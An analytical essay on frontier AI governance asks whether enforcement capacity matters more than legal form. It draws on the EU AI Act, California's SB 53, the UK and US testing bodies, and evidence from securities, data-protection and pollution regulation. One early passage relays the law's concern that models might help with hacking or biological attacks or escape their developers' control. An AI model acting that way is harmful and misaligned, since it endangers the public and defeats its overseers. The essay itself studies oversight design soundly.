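# Whether enforcement capacity matters more than legal form in governing frontier AI

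## What do legal form and enforcement capacity mean?

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are among the best known. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) defines frontier systems as general-purpose ones that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced systems, so the frontier moves whenever somebody builds a better model. A statute needs a more fixed definition, and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. The law's heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million (*California SB 53 September 2025*, text reproduced in AGORA's archive of AI laws, 2025).

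California's act states the legislature's concern that frontier models might help with hacking or biological attacks, or escape their developers' control. In response to such worries, the European Union and California passed laws. Britain and the US federal government set up expert bodies that test models before release, but only with the developers' agreement. Companies have also made their own pledges. People often conflate two differences among these measures: whether they are legally binding, and whether anyone outside a company can tell if it is complying.

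Legal form covers whether a rule is legally binding, whom it applies to, and what powers and penalties it provides. Anyone can find these details in the rule's text. For example, Article 101 of the EU AI Act allows providers of general-purpose AI models (the act's term for models usable for many tasks) to be fined up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Enforcement capacity means the staff, skills, money, tools and working access an overseer has, and its readiness to use them. It is much harder to assess than legal form. A staff list shows how many people an agency employs, but not whether they could find a dangerous capability that the developer had missed. Readiness is even harder to observe. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff at the US testing centre were reporting informally to a White House office, which raised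 concerns about the centre's independence. Such an arrangement could change which findings the centre pursues without changing its headcount or skills.

Overseers use much of their capacity for verification, which means having someone other than the developer check whether a claim about a model or a safety practice is true. How much checking a rule needs depends partly on how legislators wrote it. Schuett and colleagues point out that specific rules are easier to enforce than broad principles ("frontier AI systems should be safe and secure"), but that principles adapt better when nobody yet knows the right precautions. Vague duties therefore call for more expert overseers than precise duties do, and many duties in frontier AI are still vague.

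### A right of access, and people who can use it

A power to demand access to a model is part of legal form because it is a permission. The people who know how to use that access, and the computers they need, are part of enforcement capacity. In the European Commission's consolidated text, Article 92 of the EU AI Act gives this power to the AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models for the Commission. The office may evaluate a model when documents alone do not settle whether the provider complies, or when it wants to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission may request access through APIs, the interfaces by which outside software queries a model, or through other technical means, including source code. It may also appoint independent experts to do the evaluation.

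As a workable test, a feature of a regulatory system counts as legal form if a legislature would have to amend a statute to change it, and as enforcement capacity if a bigger budget, more hiring or a decision to open a case would be enough.

Legal form and enforcement capacity are worth distinguishing because the Commission can have a clear right to appoint outside experts even if too few qualified people are available. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, described the unit that oversees the riskiest models as small, and the pool of independent evaluators qualified to assess them as "thinner still".

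A government body can also have access to models without a legal right to it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, write that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the government body that tests models in Britain, has no legal power to compel companies to share them and relies on their goodwill. The institute still receives recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). That access counts as capacity while it lasts, because the testers can work with it, but it lacks legal form. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, reached much the same diagnosis in July 2026; MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap* (2026) summarises its report as finding world-class technical capacity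 that still depends on voluntary cooperation. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists statutory powers for model access, independent verification of safety claims and a power to stop a developer under separate headings, as distinct gaps in British policy.

### Four combinations

Rules can be binding or voluntary, and someone may or may not be able to check whether they are followed. The main arrangements for frontier AI fall among these four combinations roughly as follows.

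| Arrangement | Binding in law? | Checked by an outsider? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Beginning: the AI Office could compel nothing from model providers until August 2026 |
| SB 53 | Yes | Little: the state receives reports, but nobody has a right to test the models |
| UK AISI | No | Yes, by testing models with the developer's agreement |
| CAISI, the US testing centre | No | Yes, by testing models with the developer's agreement |
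| Company pledges | No | Only if the company invites someone in |

None of the five is fully both binding and checked. The EU comes closest and is moving further in that direction. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Reading a company's answers is a form of checking, though a weaker one than testing the model.

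California nearly adopted a stronger version. Legislators amended SB 53 in July 2025 to require developers to hire a third-party evaluator, but removed the requirement before final passage, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine frontier AI frameworks by CSIS, a Washington think tank. Developers now have to disclose how far they involved outside evaluators, and may report that they involved none.

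According to CSIS, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. PBS News refers to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which appears to be the same body renamed. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a federal framework for testing models' hacking abilities, which the White House completed in August 2026, is also voluntary.

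The best-known company pledges are the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024, which 20 companies signed. In a September 2026 letter to the US Senate, a coalition of advocacy groups made the usual complaint about such pledges, that voluntary commitments to transparency "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to" (Americans for Responsible Innovation [ARI], 2026). The coalition asked for mandatory audits by independent auditors. This request combines legal form with enforcement capacity and leaves open which would matter more.

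### What would count as a change in behaviour

A regime constrains a developer if the developer does something it would not have done without the regime. Four kinds of visible event can be evidence of this, though some are better evidence than others: the developer delays a release, changes a safeguard, reports an incident or publishes a document.

Published documents are easy to count but can mislead about a law's effect. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework that describes which dangers they test for and what they will do about them. But the legislature acknowledged in the act's findings that the major developers had already published such frameworks voluntarily. A framework on a company's website in 2026 is therefore very weak evidence that the law changed anything, though it would be stronger evidence if the company had never had one before. CSIS found that the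 modest state bills, which mirrored existing industry practice, became law while the heavier ones failed, so industry practice may have influenced SB 53 at least as much as it was influenced by it.

The number of incident reports is hard to interpret because it depends on both how many accidents happen and how candidly they are reported, so a low number does not necessarily mean safety. Outsiders cannot yet count California's reports, because they are exempt from the state's public records law and the duty to publish anonymised summaries does not start until 1 January 2027.

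A changed safeguard is stronger evidence, because it takes the company effort and alters what the model will do for its users. The UK AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes this kind of work, in which the institute's researchers look for vulnerabilities in Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems and help strengthen the protections. Such a case is convincing when an outsider finds a vulnerability, the developer makes a change, and a second test shows that the change worked. A testing body's account of its own usefulness deserves somewhat less weight without those details.

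Of the four, delay hurts the developer most, so it is the hardest to dismiss. It is also the hardest to establish, because one has to know when the company meant to release the model, and companies postpone products for many ordinary reasons.

All four measures share a further problem when the scheme is voluntary. The developers who agree to testing may be the ones who would have fixed the fault anyway. This is a selection effect, in which a comparison misleads because those who joined a scheme already differed from those who did not. The problem is smaller with binding rules because they also apply, at least formally, to reluctant developers.

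### The arithmetic of deterrence

The standard account of why penalties change behaviour comes from the economist Gary Becker. Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, meant it to cover tax evasion and white-collar offences as well as burglary. People break a rule, on this account, when they expect to do better by breaking it than by spending their time and resources on something else. Let Y be the income from the offence, f the punishment converted into money, p the probability of conviction, and U the value the offender places on a sum of money. The expected value of offending is then

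pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y).

For an offender who is indifferent to risk, U(Y) is simply Y, and the expression shrinks to Y − pf. Breaking the rule pays whenever the gain exceeds pf, the expected penalty. Becker worked with a single probability. For a regulator it helps to split it, because finding a breach and punishing it are separate jobs:

**expected penalty = chance of detection × chance of sanction once detected × size of penalty**

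A hypothetical developer has a turnover of €20 billion, and the law caps fines at 3% of turnover, or €600 million. The regulator has a 5% chance of detecting a given breach and, if it does, a 20% chance of imposing the full fine. Breaking the rule would earn the developer €100 million, perhaps by getting a model to market before a rival.

| Case | Detection | Sanction once detected | Penalty | Expected penalty |
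| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 5% | 20% | €600 million | €6 million |
| Double the fine | 5% | 20% | €1.2 billion | €12 million |
| Double both chances | 10% | 40% | €600 million | €24 million |
| Much stronger enforcement | 50% | 40% | €600 million | €120 million |
| Perfect enforcement, penalty cap of €1 million | 100% | 100% | €1 million | €1 million |

Doubling both chances does twice as much as doubling the fine, but this comparison slightly favours enforcement because it doubles two numbers instead of one. Doubling the chance of detection alone would give €12 million, the same as doubling the fine. Becker showed that equal percentage changes in probability and punishment have equal effects on offenders who are indifferent to risk. Offenders who like risk respond more to the probability, while those who dislike it respond more to the punishment. Becker cites estimates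 from US state data on seven felonies in which probability usually mattered more, although findings about crimes such as robbery and car theft are weak evidence of how a company's board thinks.

The two levers in this example differ in how far each would have to move. If the chances of detection and sanction stayed at their starting values, the fine would have to exceed €10 billion, half the developer's turnover, to outweigh the gain. If the fine stayed at €600 million, the combined chance of detection and sanction would have to exceed one in six, which would be hard for a new regulator to achieve but is at least imaginable. A very large fine can also make a sanction less likely. Becker noted that judges and juries may refuse to convict when punishments are very high. If doubling the fine in the example halved the chance of sanction, the expected penalty would stay at €6 million.

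The last row of the table shows a limit of enforcement capacity. If fines are capped at €1 million, the developer is still €99 million better off for breaking the rule even when the overseer catches and punishes every breach, and hiring more staff won't change that. The case is plausible, since SB 53 has a cap of $1 million. But that cap applies per violation, so a great deal could depend on how a court counts violations.

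Penalty size is a matter of form, but the probabilities of detection and sanction depend on both form and capacity. Penalty size should include more than fines, because the AI Office can order a provider to withdraw a model from the European market, which might cost far more than 3% of turnover. Detection depends mostly on capacity, but SB 53's legal protections for whistleblowers raise the odds of detection without adding inspectors. For sanctions in California, the rule that only the Attorney General can sue is a matter of form, and the Attorney General's willingness to sue is a matter of capacity.

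Becker also saw why governments might neglect the probability of punishment. Police and courts cost money, so governments face steady political pressure to spend little on them and compensate with harsh punishments. A legislature can raise a maximum fine by amending one line of a law, but employing people who can test frontier models requires funding every year.

### What the formula leaves out

UK AISI and CAISI cannot impose penalties, so the expected penalty is zero. By this calculation, they should have no effect on developers. If their testing does change what developers do, the cause must be something other than the threat of a penalty from them.

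Reputation is one possible source of pressure on developers. Customers, investors and a company's own engineers may react to a bad finding even without a fine, and a lawsuit over a $1 million penalty could hurt a developer far more than the penalty itself. Governments can also hint at future laws. eWeek reported that Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, defended voluntary testing in 2026 but declined to rule out legislation. A developer might cooperate now partly to keep testing voluntary.

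Habit also affects compliance. Large companies employ people whose job is to follow the rules, and those people don't recalculate the odds of getting caught every day. Engineers will probably comply more willingly with a rule they think is sensible than with one they regard as paperwork. Becker included such influences in a catch-all variable that covers, among other things, a person's willingness to commit an illegal act. But that variable is separate from the calculation that multiplies the odds of getting caught by the penalty, and the theory offers no way to measure it for an AI company.

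A penalty cannot deter honest error, because a developer that does not know what its model can do is not weighing the risk of a penalty. Both laws allow for such errors. The European Commission can fine a provider only for an intentional or negligent breach, and SB 53 excuses a false statement if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time. A skilled tester can help in these cases by telling the developer something it did not know. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit UK AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before release, at a time when the expected legal penalty was zero.

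## Does a binding law change behaviour if nobody enforces it?

UK AISI has testers but no penalties, whereas many stock-market regulators have had penalties in the statute that nobody applied. Insider trading, which means trading shares using information the public lacks, is a well-documented case. Bhattacharya and Daouk's *The World Price of Insider Trading* (2002) found that 87 of the 103 countries with stock markets had laws against it, but only 38 had seen prosecutions. Before 1990, 34 countries had such laws and 9 had seen prosecutions.

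To see whether insider-trading laws mattered, Bhattacharya and Daouk tracked each country's cost of equity, the return that shareholders demand for holding its companies' shares. Outsiders who fear trading against better-informed insiders demand a higher return. After controlling for other influences, they found that the cost of equity did not change when a country introduced an insider-trading law, but fell significantly after the first prosecution.

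This is only indirect evidence about behaviour, because it records what investors believed about insiders, not what insiders did. Causation is also uncertain, since a government that reforms its courts may prosecute insider trading for the first time and make investment safer in other ways at the same time. The two economists conceded in a later paper that simple regressions could attribute the effects of such a reform to the prosecution, and that a first prosecution is a crude sign of enforcement. It misses out-of-court settlements, and a regulator so feared that nobody offends would have no cases to bring.

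### How an unenforced law can do harm

Bhattacharya and Daouk (2009), in *When No Law is Better Than a Good Law*, argue that an unenforced law can leave people worse off than no law at all. Their argument depends on two conditions. First, the law must address a prisoner's dilemma, where everyone gains if all hold back but each person gains by cheating. Second, some people must obey the law without enforcement, out of conscience, social pressure or caution.

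Suppose two traders each earn 3 if both hold back and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat earns 4 and the other earns 0. With no law, each trader earns more by cheating, whatever the other does, so both cheat and earn 1. If a law against cheating is enforced, both hold back and earn 3. If the law is not enforced and only one trader obeys it, that trader earns 0, which is less than with no law. The unenforced law therefore harms the trader who obeys it, but not necessarily society as a whole, since total earnings in this example rise from 2 to 4.

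To show how companies might lose as well, Bhattacharya and Daouk modelled a share market. For every ordinary trader there are γ insiders, whose information is right with probability q. A fraction f of insiders will ignore a law that nobody enforces. Dealers protect themselves by marking down the price at which they buy. If a share is equally likely to end up €1 above or €1 below its average value, the markdown with no law is

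(2q − 1) × γ/(1 + γ),

because every insider trades, but on poor information. Under an unenforced law fewer insiders trade. If those who remain pay to make their information perfect, the markdown becomes

fγ/(1 + fγ).

The table uses made-up values, with one insider for every two ordinary traders (γ = 0.5) and information that is right 60% of the time (q = 0.6).

| Situation | Markdown on each share |
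| --- | --- |
| No law | 7 cents |
| Unenforced law, 60% of insiders ignore it | 23 cents |
| Unenforced law, 10% of insiders ignore it | 5 cents |
| Enforced law | 0 |

With these values, an unenforced law is better than no law only if more than about six insiders in seven obey it anyway.

The model's explanation for why the remaining insiders start paying for better information is doubtful. They do so only because the model has each of them trade two shares under the unenforced law, instead of one. The intuition offered is that they face less competition, but in the algebra, perfect information adds the same amount to the profit on each share as it did before. If the lawbreakers did not trade more heavily, they would have no new reason to improve their information, and the markdown would not grow in this way.

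The test of this prediction covered 22 developed and 33 emerging stock markets, with data running to 1998. In emerging markets, the cost of equity rose when a country passed an insider-trading law and didn't enforce it. In developed markets, it did not change significantly. Enforced laws were associated with a lower cost of equity in both groups. Some rich countries also failed to prosecute. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand all had laws but no prosecutions by the end of 1998.

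This time Bhattacharya and Daouk tested for reverse causation. A country might pass a law because its cost of equity had risen, and the law would then appear to have caused the rise. They estimated three equations together, for the cost of equity, the passing of laws and enforcement. The past cost of equity did not predict new laws, but it did predict enforcement, which tended to follow when the cost of equity was already low. The evidence that unenforced laws do harm is therefore somewhat more believable than the evidence that enforced laws help, though a reform or crisis left out of the equations could still distort both.

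Other checks gave mixed results. When countries were sorted by corruption instead of wealth, unenforced laws were associated with a higher cost of equity in corrupt countries and a lower one in clean countries, as the model predicts. Three other proxies for respect for the law, including a survey measure of trust, produced no significant results.

Mexico banned insider trading in 1975 but had still not enforced the ban by 1998, according to Bhattacharya's conference address *When No Law is Better Than a Good Law*. When Mexican companies announced news between 1994 and 1997, their share prices did not move. The study behind the address considered five explanations and ruled out all but rampant insider trading, meaning that insiders had already traded on the news before the public heard it. *The Need for Both Strong Regulators and Strong Laws* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance,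 2012) reports similar evidence from China. It describes an attempt to separate the design of new laws from their implementation, and concludes that strong law combined with weak regulation might worsen market conditions.

Bhattacharya and Daouk exclude pollution laws from their argument, because polluting does not protect a company from other people's pollution. Frontier AI may fit their conditions better. A developer that skimps on safety testing puts others at risk, but it also protects itself against rivals who might reach the market first. If an unenforced law slowed only the conscientious developers, the others would gain an advantage. It does not follow that they would then skimp on testing more than before, and the share-market model assumes the equivalent step without proving it.

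The content of the law still matters. *Insider Trading Laws and Stock Markets Around the World* finds that countries with stricter insider-trading laws generally have more accurate share prices and easier trading, but these countries may also differ in other ways, including how hard they enforce their laws. *Legal Risk and Insider Trading* (Kacperczyk and Pagnotta, 2023) offers firmer evidence from a single country that does prosecute. It uses records of 530 investigations by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to examine two increases in expected penalties that the traders had probably not caused. Insiders traded less aggressively afterwards and saved their trades for more valuable tips, much as Becker's formula would suggest, but they had reason to think they were being watched.

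### New accounting rules, with and without new enforcement

Accounting is a closer comparison, because many countries adopted the same rules at about the same time and only some of them changed enforcement. From 2005 the EU required companies on its regulated stock markets to report under International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS), a common set of accounting rules. Several researchers found that markets improved afterwards, but the standards were not necessarily the cause.

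Christensen, Hail and Leuz (2013), in *Mandatory IFRS Reporting and Changes in Enforcement*, examined what else changed when countries adopted the IFRS accounting standards. They surveyed securities regulators, PwC accountants and academics to find out when 56 countries had substantially changed how they enforced financial reporting rules, for example by creating a supervisory agency or starting to review company accounts without waiting for a complaint. They then measured liquidity, the ease with which investors can buy and sell a share without moving its price. Liquidity rose by 18% to 23% in the five countries that strengthened enforcement as they adopted the standards (Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the UK). There was little sign of a benefit elsewhere.

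Christensen and colleagues tested whether any new rule would have worked in those five countries because they had better institutions. They looked at countries with equally strong regulation that had adopted the standards without changing enforcement. In most versions of the test, those countries showed no significant gain.

Two other comparisons help separate the effect of the standards from the effect of enforcement. Some companies had been using the international standards voluntarily for years, so the mandate changed little about their accounting. Their liquidity rose too, but only in the EU countries that changed enforcement. Japan strengthened enforcement in 2005 without adopting the standards, and liquidity rose there as well.

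Reverse causation is less of a worry here than in the insider-trading studies. Christensen and colleagues measured liquidity every quarter, and companies in the same country switched standards in different quarters because their financial years ended at different times. This let them filter out shocks that hit a whole country at once, including other EU financial laws of the period. But governments still chose when to strengthen enforcement, and some may have changed other things alongside it, such as the regulation of auditors. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge this and present their results mainly as evidence that the standards did not cause the change in liquidity. They also cannot rule out that good standards have to be in place before enforcement does much good.

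The study also doesn't cleanly separate legal form from enforcement capacity. Starting proactive reviews may need only staff and a decision to begin, whereas setting up a new agency usually requires legislation. So in some of these countries, a change in legal form probably created the capacity.

### Counting powers or counting people

A well-known study seems to contradict all this. In *What Works in Securities Laws?*, La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer (2006) asked one lawyer in each of 49 countries to describe the rules for selling new shares to the public. They used the answers to score each country on how much a company had to disclose to investors, how easily investors could recover losses from misleading statements, and how strong public enforcement was. They then compared these scores with the size and activity of each country's stock market.

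Disclosure and liability rules were both associated with larger markets. Public enforcement on its own was linked to only two of seven market measures. In regressions that included all three scores, disclosure was significant every time and public enforcement never was. The paper concluded that public enforcement plays "a modest role at best". The World Bank adopted this view and advised that private monitoring and enforcement did more for financial development.

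The finding was less settled than it looked. In an October 2002 draft that also covered 49 countries, the same three economists had reported that public enforcement does benefit markets, especially where the bureaucracy is efficient (La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer, 2002, *What Works in Securities Laws?*).

The larger difficulty is that the published study measured public enforcement almost entirely by legal form. Its score covered the regulator's independence, its powers to make rules, investigate and issue orders, and the criminal penalties available, so a regulator with no staff could score highly.

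*Public and Private Enforcement of Securities Laws* (Jackson and Roe, 2009) instead measured enforcement by the securities regulator's staff per million inhabitants and its budget as a share of national income. Canada had nearly 39 staff per million people, while Spain, with an economy of similar size, had just over eight. France had one of the higher scores for formal powers, yet its regulator's budget was about a third of the average. The Netherlands had slightly below-average powers and well above-average resources. Across all the countries, the correlation between formal powers and resources never exceeded 0.5, and two leading scores of formal powers were inconsistent with each other.

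Jackson and Roe then reran the earlier analysis. In eight regressions that included both regulatory resources and formal powers, resources were significantly linked to market development in seven and formal powers in one. Raising an average country's regulatory budget by one standard deviation was associated with an estimated near doubling of its stock market's value relative to the economy, compared with a rise of less than 20% for a one-standard-deviation increase in disclosure rules. The budget increase is large, though, since it would more than double what an average country spends.

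With samples of only a few dozen countries, a handful of unusual places can drive such results. Hong Kong has both a huge stock market and an intensively staffed regulator. Nigeria's reported regulatory budget, as a share of the economy, was four times that of the US, and Jackson and Roe suspected a misplaced decimal point. When they limited the influence of extreme values, resources remained significant in 71% of regressions by one method and 50% by another. Disclosure was significant in 54% and 63%, respectively. Resources and disclosure therefore seem to perform about equally well, though neither predicted how efficient or stable a market was. The liability rules that La Porta and colleagues had favoured performed poorly throughout.

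Reverse causation is a serious problem for both sides. A country with a big stock market has many shareholders who vote, and they may demand a well-funded regulator. It also has more experience of fraud, and so more reason to write detailed disclosure rules. La Porta and colleagues tried to address this by using the origin of each country's legal system, which long predates its modern stock market, but they acknowledged that they could not establish cause with certainty. Jackson and Roe found that this method gave no significant results for either resources or disclosure, and they expect causation to run in both directions.

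Congress cut the SEC's funding while share prices soared in the 1990s and raised it after the Enron accounting scandal, which is evidence against the idea that big markets simply produce big regulators. Lohse, Pascalau and Thomann (2014), in *Public enforcement of securities market rules*, used such changes to study the SEC from shortly after the Second World War to 2010. They found that increases in its resources improved companies' compliance. Studying one country removes the effect of permanent differences between nations, but not the effect of scandals, which can frighten companies into behaving better at the same time as they prompt Congress to raise the budget.

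Much of the dispute comes from imprecise names for what was measured. La Porta and colleagues showed that a regulator's powers on paper predict little, while Jackson and Roe showed that its resources predict a good deal more. Resources are a large part of enforcement capacity, but not all of it. Jackson and Roe note that the US and Britain had similar resources, but the US imposed many more formal sanctions.

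The disclosure and liability rules that La Porta and colleagues studied were supposed to work by giving investors information and the right to sue, so their findings do not show that laws work unaided. Jackson and Roe add that disclosure relies on public regulators to punish companies that lie. SB 53 also depends heavily on disclosure, but only California's Attorney General can sue under it, so the public cannot enforce it.

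### Europe's data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) resembles the AI laws more closely. It has applied since May 2018, covers nearly every company that handles Europeans' personal data, and allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher. National authorities enforce it, and the authority in the country where a company has its main European base usually leads cross-border cases. For Meta, Google, Apple and TikTok, that country is Ireland.

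This gave Ireland a large share of the enforcement work for its size. The Irish Data Protection Commission had around 30 staff in 2014 and about 200 by 2023. That year it completed 19 inquiries and imposed fines of about €1.55 billion. The law firm DLA Piper counted €5.88 billion in GDPR fines across Europe by January 2025, of which Ireland had imposed €3.5 billion. Ireland fined TikTok a further €530 million in May 2025. Spain's authority instead issues hundreds of mostly small fines a year.

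Headcount explains only part of this. In two cases where Irish staff had already done the investigating, a legal procedure that let other countries override a reluctant enforcer changed the outcome. In December 2020 Ireland proposed to fine WhatsApp between €30 million and €50 million, but the board of European data protection authorities made it reconsider, and the fine in 2021 was €225 million. In July 2022 Ireland proposed no fine for Meta's transfers of data to the US, but the board overruled it, and Meta received a record €1.2 billion fine in 2023.

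Companies began to change their conduct before any of the large fines. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked more than 27,000 websites and found that, in the week after the law took effect, they cut their use of outside technology suppliers, such as advertising and analytics firms, by 15% for visitors from the EU. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer and colleagues, 2024) used records from a large cloud-computing provider and found that European firms reduced the data they stored by 26% relative to comparable American firms.

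Reverse causation is unlikely, because legislators had fixed the law's starting date two years earlier. The Cambridge Analytica scandal, over the harvesting of Facebook users' data for political campaigns, is a bigger concern. It broke two months before the law took effect and might have made companies more careful even without the law. The comparison with American firms helps address this, since they were exposed to the same scandal.

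So a binding law can change behaviour before anyone enforces it, at least when companies expect enforcement. But by the end of 2018, websites' overall use of outside suppliers had returned to its earlier level. The reduction persisted only in advertising, the category that regulators were watching most closely.

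## Do more inspectors produce more compliance?

The websites in the data protection study kept up their restraint where regulators were watching, which suggests that more inspections would produce more compliance. Simple comparisons between companies can't show this, because inspectors usually go where they expect trouble. Frequently inspected companies therefore tend to break more rules than rarely inspected ones, which can make inspections look harmful. If an agency instead picks companies at random, any later difference between those companies and the rest is probably due to the inspections.

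Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, randomly selected some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection (Levine 2012, testimony to Congress). *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson 2012) compared 409 of those workplaces with 409 similar, eligible workplaces that the agency had not chosen. Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. Both estimates are imprecise. The true fall could have been as small as 2% for injuries and 8% for their cost, though zero is unlikely. The study found no sign that inspected companies lost jobs or sales.

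The trial is strong evidence that a visit does some good, but it compares a random visit with no random visit, so it does not show what a second or third would add. It also does not show whether injuries fell because inspectors pointed out hazards that owners had not noticed, such as an unguarded saw, or because they issued fines. The difference matters a good deal for UK AISI, which can point out problems but cannot fine anyone.

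### A fine on the mill next door

Evidence from American paper mills suggests that punishing one company can change how other companies behave too. *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) followed 217 large pulp and paper mills from 1988 to 1996. The mills had to report their water pollution every month, and 23 state and federal authorities policed them. Over the nine years, the mills committed 423 violations and the authorities imposed only 24 fines, averaging $48,000.

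In the year after a mill was fined, the chance of a violation fell by about two-thirds across the state. The fined mill's neighbours improved almost as much as the fined mill did. In the second year the effect shrank to about 27%. Violations were already rare, at a little over 2% of mills in an average month, so even a large proportional fall meant only a modest drop in their number.

Becker's formula helps explain this if we treat the probability of a sanction as the mill's own guess. Suppose a mill's managers put the chance of a fine for a violation at one in twenty, then raise it to one in five after reading that the regulator has fined a competitor upstream. Their expected penalty has quadrupled because the regulator has shown it is ready to use its powers, even though the legislature has passed no new law and the regulator has hired nobody.

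Shimshack and Ward detected no effect from formal notices and administrative orders that carried no fine. An extra inspection reduced violations, but by much less than an extra fine, and most of the benefit was gone after a year. This does not show that inspections are dispensable, because each mill already received about one a year and the estimate covers only the effect of adding another. Regulators also relied on inspections to gather evidence for penalties and to check the mills' own reports.

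The study was observational, and only eight of the 23 authorities fined anyone for these violations. A regulator might impose a fine after an unusually bad spell that would have ended anyway, or a new state government might fine one mill while putting pressure on all of them in other ways. Shimshack and Ward adjusted for lasting differences between mills and for inspectors' habit of visiting the worst ones, but they could not randomize the timing of fines. I trust the direction of the result more than its size.

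The figures also came from the mills themselves. Managers could be jailed for falsifying them. If mills lied when no inspector was present, one would expect them to report more pollution in months when one was, but they did not report noticeably more. That check would miss a mill that really did clean up for the visit, and mills could prepare because inspectors had to discuss their plans with management beforehand.

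### Twice as many inspections in Gujarat

The most direct test of adding inspections comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, whose pollution control board oversees roughly 20,000 plants. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment, run with the board, that doubled the inspection rate for a randomly chosen group of plants and raised compliance only slightly. The extra inspections were assigned at random, so officials could not choose which of these plants to visit.

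The board had the power to order a utility to cut off a plant's electricity, and it used that power surprisingly often, but saved it for the worst cases. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) matched the board's inspections with what it did afterwards. Plants that exceeded a pollution limit by less than half received a closure warning or a disconnection order in under 10% of cases, compared with over 70% for plants at more than ten times the limit.

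An extra inspection was therefore likely to lead to punishment only if it caught an extreme polluter, and the random visits caught fewer extreme polluters than those officials chose themselves. As a hypothetical example of how much this can matter, suppose 10 plants in 100 are extreme polluters, and the board punishes 70% of those it catches.

| Inspections | Extreme polluters reached | Severe penalties |
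| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 at random | 2 | 1.4 |
| 40 at random | 4 | 2.8 |
| 20, half of them sent to the worst plants | 10 | 7 |

In this example, doubling the random inspections does far less than aiming half of the original 20 well.

To estimate the real difference, Duflo and colleagues built a model of a regulator that sees a rough signal of each plant's pollution and sends inspectors where they will reduce it most. They used the experiment to set the model's main values. On their estimates, half of the plants would normally get less than one inspection a year, while those that officials expected to be dirtiest might get ten. In a simulation that assumed officials choose targets to reduce pollution, targeted inspections reduced it three times as much as the same number assigned at random. If some officials chose targets to collect bribes or protect friends, the case for discretion would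 be weaker. In the model, the board also had poor information about pollution, so better monitoring would have reduced emissions further.

There are a few plausible reasons why California's random inspections worked noticeably better than Gujarat's. Cal/OSHA drew names from dangerous industries, so its lottery was partly targeted. In Gujarat, officials were already visiting many plants, including the ones they most suspected, and the random visits were added to these. The two studies also measured different outcomes, injuries in California and pollution in Gujarat. Together, the results are a reason not to use the number of inspections as a measure of enforcement.

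### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Duflo, Greenstone and their colleagues ran a second experiment with the same board at the same time. It changed the auditors' incentives but not the number of audits.

Since 1996 a court-ordered scheme had required Gujarat's more polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by a private firm, which the plant chose and paid. The written rules were strict. Auditors had to hold technical qualifications, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and risked losing their licence for a false report. A plant that submitted no audit risked closure. Yet plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when proper measurements at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000. Some auditors were evidently reporting readings they had not taken.

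The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For a randomly chosen half, the researchers made three changes at the start and a fourth in the second year:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work.
- They sent engineers from independent colleges, unannounced, to repeat a random 20% of the readings.
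- In the second year, they paid auditors more if their readings had matched the engineers' readings closely.

Late in the second year, they also sent engineers to a sample of the remaining plants to compare auditors' reports with independent measurements under both systems. The old system did worst on airborne particles. Its auditors reported only 7% of plants as over the limit, while the engineers found 59% over it. The auditors' readings also clustered suspiciously between 75% and 100% of the limit.

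| System | Auditors' readings just under the limit | Engineers' readings just under the limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plant chooses and pays the auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Reformed audits | 39% | 14% |

The gap in the second row shows that the reform did not end false reporting, but across all the pollutants, auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year and reported more honestly under the new one. These firms had the skill to measure pollution under either system, so better auditors joining the reformed scheme cannot explain the result.

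Pollution fell too. Six months after the last audits, average readings at the reformed plants were 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. Most of the drop was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group accounted for part of the difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, which they thought were genuine, the difference shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

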